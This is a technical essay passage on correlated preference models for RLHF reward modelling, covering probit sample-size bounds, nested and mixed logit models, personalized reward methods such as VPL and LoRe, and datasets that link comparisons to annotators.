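If utilities are normal, rankings of three determine every spread on the right, and therefore how the two tastes are correlated. But the rankings can provide extremely little evidence about that correlation. Suppose all four answers have utilities of variance 1, and the good answers have means 5 higher than the poor ones. In one probit model, the utilities of two answers have a correlation of 0.45 if they differ only in quality, and −0.45 if they differ in both style and quality. A second model reverses these signs. In both models, the utilities of answers of the same quality are independent. Among people who prefer the formal good answer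 to the other good one, 86% also prefer the formal poor answer to the other poor one under the first model, but only 14% do under the second.

Both models predict that people split evenly between the good answers and between the poor ones, and that nearly everyone prefers a good answer to a poor one. The models differ visibly only in whether the roughly one person in 600 who rejects the formal good answer prefers the casual poor answer or the formal poor one. Whether the estimate is 86% or 14% depends on those few votes, which could just as easily come from careless annotators. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues exclude such cases from their finite-data guarantees by assuming that every ranking of any three options has some minimum probability.

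The estimated correlation is more trustworthy when the responses are close enough in quality for every ranking to be common, but it still depends on the normal assumption. A developer can check it with linked comparisons, in which the same annotator compares the two good answers and then the two poor ones. Half of the annotators choose the formal answer both times in the population with matching tastes, and none do in the one with crossed tastes. Caradonna and Turansick point to work that connects one person's choices across menus, and *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) describes a new kind of data, random binary choice paths, that uniquely determines the distribution of preferences. Full rankings of all the responses would also determine how common each ranking is, but annotators can only rank a few responses at a time.

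## How many comparisons a correlated model needs

Unlimited rankings of three responses determine a correlated probit model, but developers have limited data, and sampling error can hide a correlation. Take again three responses with mean utility 0 and variance 1, where the utilities of responses 2 and 3 have a correlation of $\rho$ and response 1 is independent of both. If $\rho$ is 0, a third of annotators pick response 1 as their favourite. If $\rho$ is 0.1, that share rises only to 34.3%, so to detect the correlation, a developer has to distinguish 34.3% from one third.

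### One triple

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the correlation with a test at the 5% significance level. The usual approximation for the number of answers is

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2,$$

where $p_0$ is one third and $p_1$ is the share that response 1 gets under the true correlation.

| Correlation of responses 2 and 3 | Share picking response 1 | Favourites needed | Full rankings needed |
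|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44.95% | 134 | about 30 |
| 0.5 | 38.50% | 670 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 35.24% | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 34.27% | 20,000 | 4,900 |

Halving a weak correlation roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Near zero, changing the correlation by 0.1 shifts the share of answers that choose response 1 by only 0.9 percentage points.

Full rankings need about a quarter as many answers as naming only a favourite, because they also show whether response 1 came second or third when it isn't the favourite. With equal means, response 1 comes last as often as first, and it rarely comes between the other two if they are nearly interchangeable. It comes second 33% of the time when $\rho$ is 0 and 10% when $\rho$ is 0.9.

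Measuring a correlation takes more data than detecting it. When the correlation is near zero, estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 requires about 10,500 favourites or 2,600 full rankings. If annotators could report their utilities as exact numbers, 400 reports would be enough. Strong correlations are easier to measure, and at 0.9 about 140 full rankings give the same standard error.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that annotators make no mistakes and that the developer already knows the means and variances are equal and response 1 is independent. With annotator errors of variance 0.2, as in the earlier example, detecting a correlation of 0.9 takes about 240 favourites instead of 134.

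### Which triples to ask about

One hundred responses form 161,700 possible triples, but each pair appears in 98 of them and the developer needs only one spread per pair. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues therefore choose a much smaller set of triples to ask about.

For each response $i$, the developer arranges all the other responses in a binary tree, in which each response has at most two others directly below it. Wherever a branch connects $j$ and $k$, annotators rank the triple $i$, $j$, $k$. Their rankings give the ratio of the spread of $U_i - U_j$ to the spread of $U_i - U_k$. The developer can compare any two spreads that involve $i$ by multiplying these ratios along the branches. To compare the pair $\{i, j\}$ with the pair $\{k, l\}$, the developer goes from $\{i, j\}$ to $\{j, k\}$ in the tree for $j$, and from there to $\{k, l\}$ in the tree for $k$.

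The trees have $n(n-2)$ branches in total, so 100 responses need at most 9,800 triples. Chains must be short because errors multiply along them. If every ratio were 1% too high, a chain of 99 ratios would be 168% too high. Because the trees are binary, the design connects any two pairs in at most $4(\log_2 n + 1)$ steps, or 30 for 100 responses. With the same 1% error in each ratio, a chain of 30 would be 35% too high.

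The developer then estimates each triple separately, using the geometry described earlier, and looks for one covariance matrix that fits all the estimates. Let $s_{ij}$ again be the squared spread of $U_i - U_j$, and let $\hat r_{ijk}$ be the estimate of $s_{ij}/s_{ik}$ from one triple. The method finds the smallest $t$ for which some matrix $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$(1-t)\,\hat r_{ijk} \;\le\; \frac{s_{ij}}{s_{ik}} \;\le\; (1+t)\,\hat r_{ijk}$$

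for every chosen triple, with rows that sum to zero and a total variance of $n$. For any fixed $t$, these conditions are linear in the entries of $\Sigma$, so a computer can solve the problem efficiently by trying smaller and smaller values. A second program of the same kind combines the estimated means. As written, the first program doesn't require $\Sigma$ to be a valid covariance matrix, but a developer can add that condition without making the problem much harder.

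A simpler set, the triples that contain response 1, would also work. The proof requires only that the chosen triples include every pair and connect all pairs through short chains. These triples do both, connecting any two pairs in at most three steps, from $\{j, k\}$ to $\{1, j\}$, then to $\{1, l\}$ and on to $\{l, m\}$. For 100 responses there are 4,851 of them, about half as many as in the trees. But every menu contains response 1, so if people judge that response in an unusual way, all the estimates get worse.

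### What the estimator guarantees

The guarantee requires the same normalization as before and one more condition, which is that for any three options, each of the six possible rankings has a probability of at least $\gamma$. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm then estimates every mean and every entry of the covariance matrix to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if it receives at least

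$$N = C\,\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\gamma^{-24}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}\,\log^6\frac{n}{\gamma\varepsilon}$$

full rankings of triples that it has chosen. Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can be at most one half.

The factor $n^2$ arises because the covariance matrix has about $n^2/2$ unknown entries, and the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ arises because halving the error in an estimate takes four times as much data. The factor $\gamma^{-24}$ arises because errors can grow at each step of the proof. Converting vote shares into angles can multiply an error by about $\gamma^{-4}$, and converting angles into a covariance matrix can multiply it by another $\gamma^{-6}$. The number of answers needed grows with the square of this multiplier, so a single triple contributes a factor of $\gamma^{-20}$. Combining the triples can multiply the error by another $\gamma^{-2}$,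 because some options may have a variance that large, which brings the total to $\gamma^{-24}$.

The probabilities of the six rankings sum to 1, so $\gamma$ can't exceed one sixth and the factor is at least $6^{24}$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. With 10 responses and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives $2 \times 10^{23}$ rankings in the best case, before the constant and the logarithms. In the running example of A, its near-duplicate A′ and the independent response B, the rarest ranking is A first, B second and A′ third. Only 0.8% of people rank them this way, so the factor is about $10^{50}$.

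The theorem therefore shows how the amount of data grows with the number of responses and the accuracy required, but the total it gives is far larger than the method should need. In the opening example with a correlation of 0.9, the rarest ranking has a probability of 5%, so the bound for a single triple contains a factor of about $10^{26}$, although roughly 30 rankings detect the correlation and 140 measure it fairly well. The proof allows for the worst error at every step, and these errors are unlikely to occur together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues kept the same exponent in the version they published in 2026.

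The experiments also used a different method, fitting the probit model by maximum likelihood in 9,000 steps with 1,024 answers each, or about 9.2 million answers in total. One simulation had eight options, which form only 56 triples, so with these settings the fit would use each triple about 165,000 times. Success on this scale is little evidence of how the method performs with a few hundred answers per triple.

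### Why the number of pairs matters

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It covers every method that decides in advance how many answers to collect on each triple. Let $N_{ij}$ be the total number of answers on triples that contain both $i$ and $j$. For $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ below one sixteenth, suppose that some pair has

$$N_{ij} \le \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{4\varepsilon^2} .$$

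Then there are two probit models, both with all means zero, that the method can't reliably distinguish. For at least one of them, the method will misestimate some entry of the covariance matrix by $\varepsilon/4$ or more with probability at least $\delta$.

One model has independent utilities, all with variance 1. The other is the same except that the utilities of $i$ and $j$ have covariance $\varepsilon$. Both covariance matrices then go through the usual normalization. Answers on a triple that leaves out $i$ or $j$ have the same distribution under both models, so only the $N_{ij}$ answers on triples containing both can help tell the models apart.

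Each of those answers provides little information. A ranking depends only on the annotator's utilities, so it can't distinguish the models better than the utilities would. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of utilities is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon^2}$, which is less than $\varepsilon^2$. Divergences add over independent answers, so the total is at most $N_{ij}\varepsilon^2$. If this number is small, the data have almost the same distribution under both models, and any method that usually identifies one model correctly must often mistake the other for it.

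According to the theorem, the two covariance matrices differ by at least $\varepsilon$ in some entry, but the proof establishes a difference of only $\varepsilon/2$. The conclusion still holds, because an estimate can't be closer than $\varepsilon/4$ to both of two numbers that are $\varepsilon/2$ apart.

Any pair could be the correlated one, so the developer needs enough answers on all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. One answer on a triple covers only three pairs, so the total number of answers must grow at least as fast as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. This lower bound matches the upper bound, apart from logarithmic factors and the factor in $\gamma$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.05, each pair needs at least 300 answers.

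The table compares this minimum with a rough estimate of what a developer would need. The estimate is based on 2,600 rankings for each triple that contains response 1, the number that gave a standard error of 0.05 in the example with one triple.

| Responses | Pairs | Minimum from the lower bound | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4,500 | 95,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 490,000 | 13 million |
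| 1,000 | 499,500 | 50 million | 1.3 billion |

The minimum is low because the proof treats each answer as if it revealed the annotator's exact utilities. The rough estimate is closer to practice, but it still assumes weak correlations, equal means and annotators who make no errors.

Longer rankings might reduce these numbers. The argument with two models works for menus of any size, and a ranking of nine responses covers 36 pairs, while a ranking of three covers only three. The minimum number of answers is therefore one twelfth as large, although this doesn't prove that any method can reach that minimum.

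The lower bound does not depend on $\gamma$. In both of its models, all six rankings of any three responses are about equally common, so the bound can't be used to tell how many extra comparisons rare rankings require. They must require some. In the earlier example with formal and casual answers, the direction of the correlation depended on how one person in 600 voted, so a developer would need about 6,000 votes to see ten of that kind. But no result establishes that the number of comparisons needed grows anywhere near as fast as $\gamma^{-24}$.

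A developer who only wants the best response needs less data if utilities are independent. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) studies models in which each utility is a fixed value plus independent noise from one common distribution. Finding a response within $\varepsilon$ of the best then takes about $n/\varepsilon^2$ answers, which grows with the number of responses rather than the number of pairs. For 100 responses and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $n/\varepsilon^2$ is 40,000 and $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 4 million. The two figures are for different tasks, since the larger one is for estimating the whole covariance matrix.

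### Mixtures of logit models

The probit model needs so much data because every pair of responses has its own covariance. Other models allow correlation with fewer unknowns. In a mixture of two logit models, each annotator belongs to one of two groups, and each group has its own rewards. In the earlier pet example, the groups would be dog lovers and cat lovers, and this split is why the utilities of "cat" and "feline" are correlated. For 100 responses, this mixture has 199 unknowns, compared with 5,048 for the probit model.

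In *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins show that choice shares from menus of two and three are enough to learn such a mixture when the two groups are equally large. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) allows groups of any size. It proves that the mixture is identifiable except for a negligible set of parameter values, and gives an algorithm for identifiable mixtures that uses a number of menus proportional to $n$ and a polynomial number of answers. Two questions remained open: whether small menus are enough for an efficient algorithm of this kind, and how to learn mixtures of more than two groups.

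*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) considers mixtures of $r$ groups and gives an example of two different mixtures that produce the same answers to every comparison of two or three options. The earlier populations with matching and crossed tastes show how this can happen. Half of each population gives one ranking and half gives another, so each is the limit of a mixture of two logit models as the gaps between rewards grow. With finite gaps, a few people in each group would choose differently and reveal which population they came from, but these choices become rarer as the gaps widen, so here too the model takes many comparisons to learn because some rankings are rare.

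The same paper proves that its algorithm works if the groups are different enough from one another and the comparisons connect the options well. The algorithm first estimates each group's vote shares on pairs and then fits a logit model to each group. The number of samples it needs grows as

$$r^{3.5}\, n^3\, (\log n)^4 .$$

With two groups and 100 options, this is about 5 billion before constants. The number of groups must also be much smaller than $n^{2/7}$, which is 3.7 for 100 options and 7.2 for 1,000. The $n^3$ here is worse than the $n^2$ for the probit model, even though this model has fewer unknowns. But both are upper bounds from particular proofs, so they don't show which model would need more data in practice.

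### Without a formula for the utilities

If a developer doesn't assume normal utilities or a small number of groups, a random utility model can be any distribution over rankings of the options. Such a model is still surprisingly practical to store. *Light RUMs*, by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, shows that about $n^2$ bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to approximate its choice probabilities on every menu. However, choices from small menus give too little information about the model.

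Debreu's buses are the smallest example of how choices between pairs can fail to determine choices from a larger menu. Even when every pair of buses splits commuters evenly, the blue bus's share among all three can be anywhere from zero to 50%. It is zero if half of commuters rank the buses red A, blue, red B and the other half rank them in reverse. Data on pairs can't narrow this range, however many commuters take part. Similarly, two populations can have the same choice shares on every menu of three and still differ on a menu of a hundred.

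Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Discrete choice, permutations, and reconstruction*, prove that for some populations, an algorithm that sees only menus of up to $2^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$ options, a size that grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, has the maximum possible error on some large menus. Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates*, show that menus of the order of $\sqrt{n}$ options are enough for a small error on every menu. If the menus grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, the error on the full menu can be close to one half, even if the developer knows the exact choice shares on every menu up to that size.

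This limit matters for best-of-$N$ sampling, which uses a reward model to pick one response out of many. To predict people's favourite among 500 responses without assuming a form for the utilities, a developer would need choices from menus with on the order of 22 responses each. Annotators can't compare that many long answers at once.

Computation is less of an obstacle. *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (2023) describes a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the random utility model closest to the choice shares on all menus of a fixed size, such as three. But a model that fits every triple may still predict choices from larger menus badly. A probit model fitted to triples can be extended to menus of any size only because of the assumption that utilities are normally distributed.

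### When every response is an option

All these bounds depend on $n$, the number of options. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues apply their model to RLHF, an option is a prompt together with a response, so $n$ is much larger than the number of responses an annotator sees at once.

Suppose a dataset has 33,000 prompts, as InstructGPT's reward model did, and four responses to each. That makes 132,000 options and 8.7 billion pairs. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ again at 0.05, the lower bound requires at least 870 billion answers on triples. For most triples, annotators would also face the strange task of choosing among responses to different prompts.

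The developer could instead treat each prompt as a separate problem with four options. A full ranking of four covers all six pairs, so each prompt would need at least 300 rankings instead of one, or at least 9.9 million in total. The developer would still learn nothing about how tastes carry over from one prompt to another, such as whether someone who prefers a concise answer about history also prefers one about cooking.

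Linked comparisons, in which the same annotator judges responses to two prompts, can provide that information without asking anyone to choose between responses to different prompts. But 33,000 prompts form 544 million pairs, and each pair would need its own group of annotators.

Even a perfect estimate for all 132,000 options would not cover the new responses that the language model writes during reinforcement learning, because a covariance matrix with one row per known option has no entries for them. A usable model has to compute means and covariances from the text itself, so the number of unknowns depends on the features it uses, not on the number of responses.

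## Choosing a correlated model that can score text

Several models from economics can compute correlations from text. They make different assumptions about why utilities are correlated, so they need different data and produce different errors.

### Nested logit

The nested logit sorts responses into groups of close substitutes. Utilities are correlated within a group and independent between groups. Each group $g$ has a parameter $\lambda_g$ that is above 0 and at most 1, and a response $i$ in that group is chosen with probability

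$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda_g}}{S_g} \cdot \frac{S_g^{\lambda_g}}{\sum_h S_h^{\lambda_h}}, \qquad S_g = \sum_{j \in g} e^{r_j/\lambda_g},$$

where the sums cover only the responses on the menu. The left-hand fraction is $i$'s share of the choices that go to its group, and the right-hand fraction is the group's share of all choices. Utilities in the same group have a correlation of $1-\lambda_g^2$, so $\lambda_g = 1$ gives the ordinary logit model.

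In the pet example, suppose "cat" and "feline" form a group and all three responses have equal rewards. The share choosing "dog" is then $1/(1+2^\lambda)$, which is 33% at a correlation of 0, 38% at 0.5 and 45% at 0.9. These shares are within a percentage point of the probit shares for the blue bus.

A developer who knows the groups can estimate $\lambda$ even from unlinked votes on pairs. The log-odds of a vote between groups equal the reward gap, while the log-odds within a group equal the gap divided by $\lambda$. In the running example of A, its near-duplicate A′ and the independent response B, the votes on each of A and A′ against B imply that the reward of A′ is 0.34 higher than that of A, but the direct vote between A′ and A has log-odds of 1.58. This gives $\lambda = 0.22$ and a correlation of 0.95, which matches the correlation used to generate the votes. The fitted model predicts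 that, when offered all three, 8% of people would pick A, 38% A′ and 55% B, almost exactly the true shares.

This is consistent with the theorem that pairs can't identify a probit model, because the grouping adds the information that B is uncorrelated with the other two. If A and A′ had equal rewards, pairs would contain no information about $\lambda$. The developer would then need menus that contain both near-duplicates and an outsider.

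The main weakness is that each response belongs to only one group. If the groups reflect content, the model can't also represent a taste for formal writing that is shared across groups. It also can't represent negative correlation. Every new response must be assigned to a group, and using embeddings to do this can put it in the wrong one.

### Mixed logit

The mixed logit gives each person their own weights on the text features in a reward model's last layer. If the weights $w$ vary between people, with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$, the utilities are correlated:

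$$\begin{aligned}
U_i &= w^\top \phi_i + \varepsilon_i, \\
\mathrm{Cov}(U_i, U_j) &= \phi_i^\top S\, \phi_j \qquad (i \ne j).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the list of features of response $i$, and the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent Gumbel draws, so they add nothing to the covariance. If people differ only in how much they value detail, two detailed answers have positively correlated utilities, while a detailed answer and a terse one have negatively correlated utilities. The formula works for any response whose features the network can compute, including new ones.

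The choice probability averages the softmax over people. If $f$ is the distribution of the weights,

$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{w^\top \phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{w^\top \phi_j}}\, f(w)\, dw .$$

A computer can approximate this integral by drawing many sets of weights and averaging the results. To learn $f$, the developer needs linked comparisons or choices among at least three responses.

One weakness is that the model gives even exact paraphrases independent noise, so together they still get too large a share of the predicted choices. Suppose half the population scores "dog" 2 higher than "cat" and "feline", and the other half scores it 2 lower. The model predicts that 43% will choose "dog" from the three, instead of the correct 50%. With gaps of 5, the prediction rises to 49.5%. If the noise represents annotators' carelessness, the predicted choices will include it too, unless the developer removes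 it.

### A few types of annotator

The mixtures of logit models described earlier are mixed logits with only $K$ types of people. If type $k$ makes up a share $\eta_k$ of the population and has rewards $r_k$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U_i, U_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \big(r_k(i) - \bar r(i)\big)\big(r_k(j) - \bar r(j)\big),$$

where $\bar r(i)$ is the average reward of response $i$ over the population. The reward model needs only $K$ outputs instead of one, and the correlation can have either sign.

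The usual fitting method, expectation-maximization, estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, refits each type's rewards with annotators weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. Suppose two types are equally common, and an annotator makes three choices that each have a probability of 0.8 under type 1's rewards and 0.4 under type 2's. The annotator has an 89% chance of being type 1. After only one such choice, the chance would be 67%, so it helps a great deal to have several comparisons linked to the same annotator.

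The developer must choose $K$, and people whose tastes lie between types fit none of them well. Depending on its starting values, the procedure can also stop at a poor solution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also divides people into types. It finds that even minimal information about annotators improves the trained language model, and that a method with full feedback from each type can learn the policy with the highest average reward.

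### A probit with covariances from text

A probit model can also compute its means and covariances from features. To keep the number of parameters manageable, the developer can use a table of numbers $L$ with one row per feature and only a few columns:

$$\mu_i = m^\top \phi_i, \qquad \Sigma_{ij} = \phi_i^\top L L^\top \phi_j .$$

Each column of $L$ represents one way tastes vary, such as a liking for detail. $LL^\top$ replaces $S$ and is always a valid covariance matrix. Responses with identical features have perfectly correlated utilities, so paraphrases don't split the vote as they do in the mixed logit.

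This model has the opposite problem. Scaling up the difference between two responses' features doesn't change the predicted vote under the earlier formula for a pair. If the weight on detail has mean 1 and variance 1, the model predicts that 84% of people prefer the more detailed answer, whether it adds a page or a word. Real annotators often overlook a single word, so the developer should add judgement noise of variance $\omega^2$ to the model. With $\omega^2 = 1$, the predicted share is 76% when the answers differ by one unit of detail and 54% when they differ by a tenth of a unit.

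Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove their results for a fixed list of options with a nearly unrestricted covariance matrix, so they don't apply to this version. Their experiments with real people used films and sushi.

The table compares the models using a last layer of 4,096 features, the size in LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B. Its parameter counts include only last-layer weights and correlation parameters.

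| Model | Covariance between responses $i$ and $j$ | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 4,096 |
| Nested logit | $1.64\,(1-\lambda_g^2)$ within a group, otherwise 0 | 4,096 and one per group |
| Three types of annotator | Differences between the types' rewards | 12,290 |
| Probit, $L$ with 10 columns | $\phi_i^\top LL^\top\phi_j$ | 45,056 |
| Mixed logit, normal weights, full $S$ | $\phi_i^\top S\,\phi_j$ | 8.4 million |

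The mixed logit can also use $LL^\top$ in place of $S$, which would reduce its total to 45,056. This is the practical choice for most developers because Bradley-Terry training software needs little change. The probit is more attractive when menus contain many paraphrases.

### The case for asking about three responses

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask what data can determine the distribution of weights in a mixed logit. They assume that each annotator's reward is linear in known features, with weights drawn from an unknown distribution $f$. In their main case, each annotator answers one question and the number of annotators is unlimited.

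Pairwise comparisons are not enough to determine the distribution $f$. If half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has $-w$, every pair splits 50–50, whatever $w$ is. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved for economics in 2012 to show that, under certain conditions, asking each person to pick one favourite from three responses is enough to determine all of $f$.

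An approximation shows what the third response adds. Let $u_i$ be one person's reward for response $i$ and $\bar u$ the average of that person's rewards over a menu of $n$ responses. When the rewards are close together, the logit model gives

$$P(i) \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{u_i - \bar u}{n} + \frac{1}{2n}\Big[(u_i - \bar u)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (u_j - \bar u)^2\Big].$$

The squared terms, averaged over people, depend on how much tastes vary. The bracket is zero on a menu of two responses, because both are equally far from their average, but it is usually nonzero on a menu of three.

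For example, take a terse answer, a medium one and a detailed one. Half the population gains 2 units of reward with each step towards detail, and the other half loses 2. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly. When people choose among all three, only 12% pick the medium answer, compared with a third if nobody cared about detail. If each step were worth 1 unit, the share would be 24%. We can therefore infer how strongly people disagree about detail from the medium answer's share.

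The theorem has four conditions:

- The menu has at least three responses.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the moments of $f$ (its mean, variance and so on) to determine it.
- The features of each response can take any value in a small region around zero.
- The prompts and responses that people see don't depend on their tastes.

This agrees with the probit result that unlinked pairs can't determine correlation but choices among three options can, though the two results apply to different settings.

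| | Correlated probit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list | Responses with continuously varying features |
| Tastes | Jointly normal utilities | Almost any distribution of weights |
| Noise in each choice | None apart from the utilities | Independent Gumbel |
| Data required | Favourites among three and votes on pairs | Favourites among three |
| Bound on the number of answers | Yes | No |

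The mixed logit doesn't need votes on pairs because its features vary from menu to menu, which provides many more choice shares than a fixed list does. This is also why the theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier example of formal and casual answers, where choices among four fixed responses couldn't distinguish matching tastes from crossed ones.

This result is also consistent with the earlier finding that a probit with text features can learn covariances from pairs. Because the logistic curve is symmetric, votes on pairs depend only on odd moments of the weights, such as the mean and the average cube. If a weight is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, its average cube is $m^3 + 3ms^2$, so the mean and average cube together determine the variance unless $m$ is zero. This inference doesn't work without the normality assumption.

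The conditions are hard to meet with text. The features of real responses are scattered points in thousands of dimensions and don't fill a region. People who write their own prompts also choose topics that reflect their tastes, which violates the fourth condition. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't tell a developer how many annotators are enough.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated annotators of three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite weights. Each annotator made one choice from two or three short personality descriptions. The researchers used expectation-maximization to train several versions of Mistral 7B with DPO, and scored each type by the version that suited it best.

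| Training method | Type 1 | Type 2, opposite of type 1 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Latent types, choices from two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Latent types, choices from three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models, types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Using choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy for type 3 fell slightly. The paper's claim that this combination gives the best performance is therefore too strong. A choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of identifiability. Even the improved accuracy was far below what the models reached when the types were known.

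A second test used 1,500 simulated users from four countries, based on opinion polls, with 32 linked comparisons each. Depending on the country, the latent-type method ranged from 3 points more accurate than a single DPO model to 2 points less accurate.

Chidambaram and colleagues use "ternary preferences" for choices among three responses, while Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use it for comparisons of two responses that allow a tie. Ties matter here because a 50–50 vote can come from two groups with opposite preferences or from people who have no preference but must choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when data can distinguish these explanations.

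### Learning each annotator's rewards

If developers know which answers came from the same person, they can estimate that person's rewards directly instead of only the distribution of rewards across the population. Chidambaram and colleagues note that even two-way comparisons determine a linear reward, given enough varied pairs from one person. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, so methods for text represent each person with a short list of numbers.

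Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a neural network to compute this list. The network, called an encoder, takes several comparisons by one annotator and outputs a normal distribution over a hidden vector $z$. The reward $r(y,z)$ depends on both the response and $z$, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Training minimizes

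$$-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(y^+, z) - r(y^-, z)\big)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is a fixed prior that limits how much $z$ can vary. Utilities are correlated when the rewards of two responses rise and fall together as $z$ changes.

Their language tests used simulated people. In one test, two users judged answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers on several qualities. One user cared only about helpfulness and the other only about honesty. When the encoder received two to eight comparisons, a reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for Bradley-Terry. With four users, the figures were 61% and 53%.

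The test with two users exaggerates the benefit because the researchers removed the pairs that both users agreed on. When two users disagree on every pair and each supplies half the comparisons, no single reward can be right more than half the time.

Bradley-Terry comparisons also don't put different people's rewards on a common scale, and Poddar and colleagues found that the scale varied widely with $z$. In robot simulations, they therefore replaced each reward with the option's predicted win rate for that person. This win rate is the Borda count again, applied to one person at a time. In the same simulations, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed to learn a new user's preferences.

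Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler method. The reward model produces $B$ basic rewards $R(x,y)$, and person $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top R(x,y),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. Training fits the basic rewards and everyone's weights together. For a new person, it keeps the basic rewards fixed and fits only the weights. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several models with a similar structure, including the shared reward features of Barreto and colleagues (2025). It argues that training annotators must be diverse enough to reveal the dimensions on which people differ. If everyone in the training data likes detail equally, the model won't learn to separate detail from general quality.

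Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with Bradley-Terry and with variational preference learning (VPL), which they ran themselves. All three methods used the same fixed 4,096-dimensional embeddings. The table gives accuracy on new annotators who had each contributed a few comparisons.

| Dataset | Annotators in training / new | Comparisons each, training / new | Bradley-Terry | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
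| PRISM | 643 / 643 | about 4 / about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 / 20 | 100 / 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 / 20 | 150 / 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000 / 1,000 simulated | 45 / 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 1,000 / 1,000 simulated | 45 / 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 96.1% |

The results on PRISM and Reddit are the most relevant because the annotators were real people. On Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead over Bradley-Terry fell from 6 points to 2 when each training annotator provided 50 more comparisons, so part of the lead may come from using scarce data better.

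The 10-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large, because four two-way answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people, and annotators make mistakes. Testing LoRe with the same weights for everyone, which would make it an ordinary linear reward model, would show how much of the gain comes from personal weights. Bose and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as new annotators provided more comparisons, which suggests that personal weights account for some of the gain.

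A developer who wants a correlated model of the whole population can estimate the covariance of the weights and use it in place of $S$, with the basic rewards as features. The covariance of the fitted weights is an unreliable estimate, because with four comparisons per person, much of the variation in the fitted weights is error. Fitting the distribution of the weights directly, as in a mixed logit, avoids this problem.

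*One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests its method, meta reward modelling, on the same PRISM and Reddit TLDR data, again with 100 or 150 Reddit pairs per training annotator and 50 per new annotator. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether existing reward models can judge responses for a particular user. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Larger models weren't reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored between 63% and 67%, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored between 66% and 75%.

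### Datasets that can support these models

Few public datasets record who made each comparison or offer more than two responses per prompt.

| Dataset | Who judged | Linked by person | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TLDR | 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons each | Yes, about 4,000 pairs each | 2 |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Yes, about 5 conversations each | Up to 4 in the opening turn |
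| Community Alignment | People in five countries | Yes | 4 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | Simulated users | 8 |

PRISM is the closest match to what a correlated model needs. Its participants scored the opening responses, which gives linked rankings of up to four responses. But participants wrote their own prompts, so different people rarely judged the same response. A developer therefore can't estimate a covariance for each pair of responses and has to use a model based on text features.

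Reddit TLDR has the opposite limitation, with many comparisons per person but very few people. For a rough calculation of the trade-off, suppose the developer wants to estimate the correlation between people's weights on two features, where both weights have variance 1 and the true correlation is near zero. In each comparison, the options differ by one unit on one feature and match on the other, and annotators divide their comparisons equally between the features. The standard error of the correlation is then about $1/(R\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the number of annotators and $R$ is the share of the variance in the estimated weights that reflects real differences between people.

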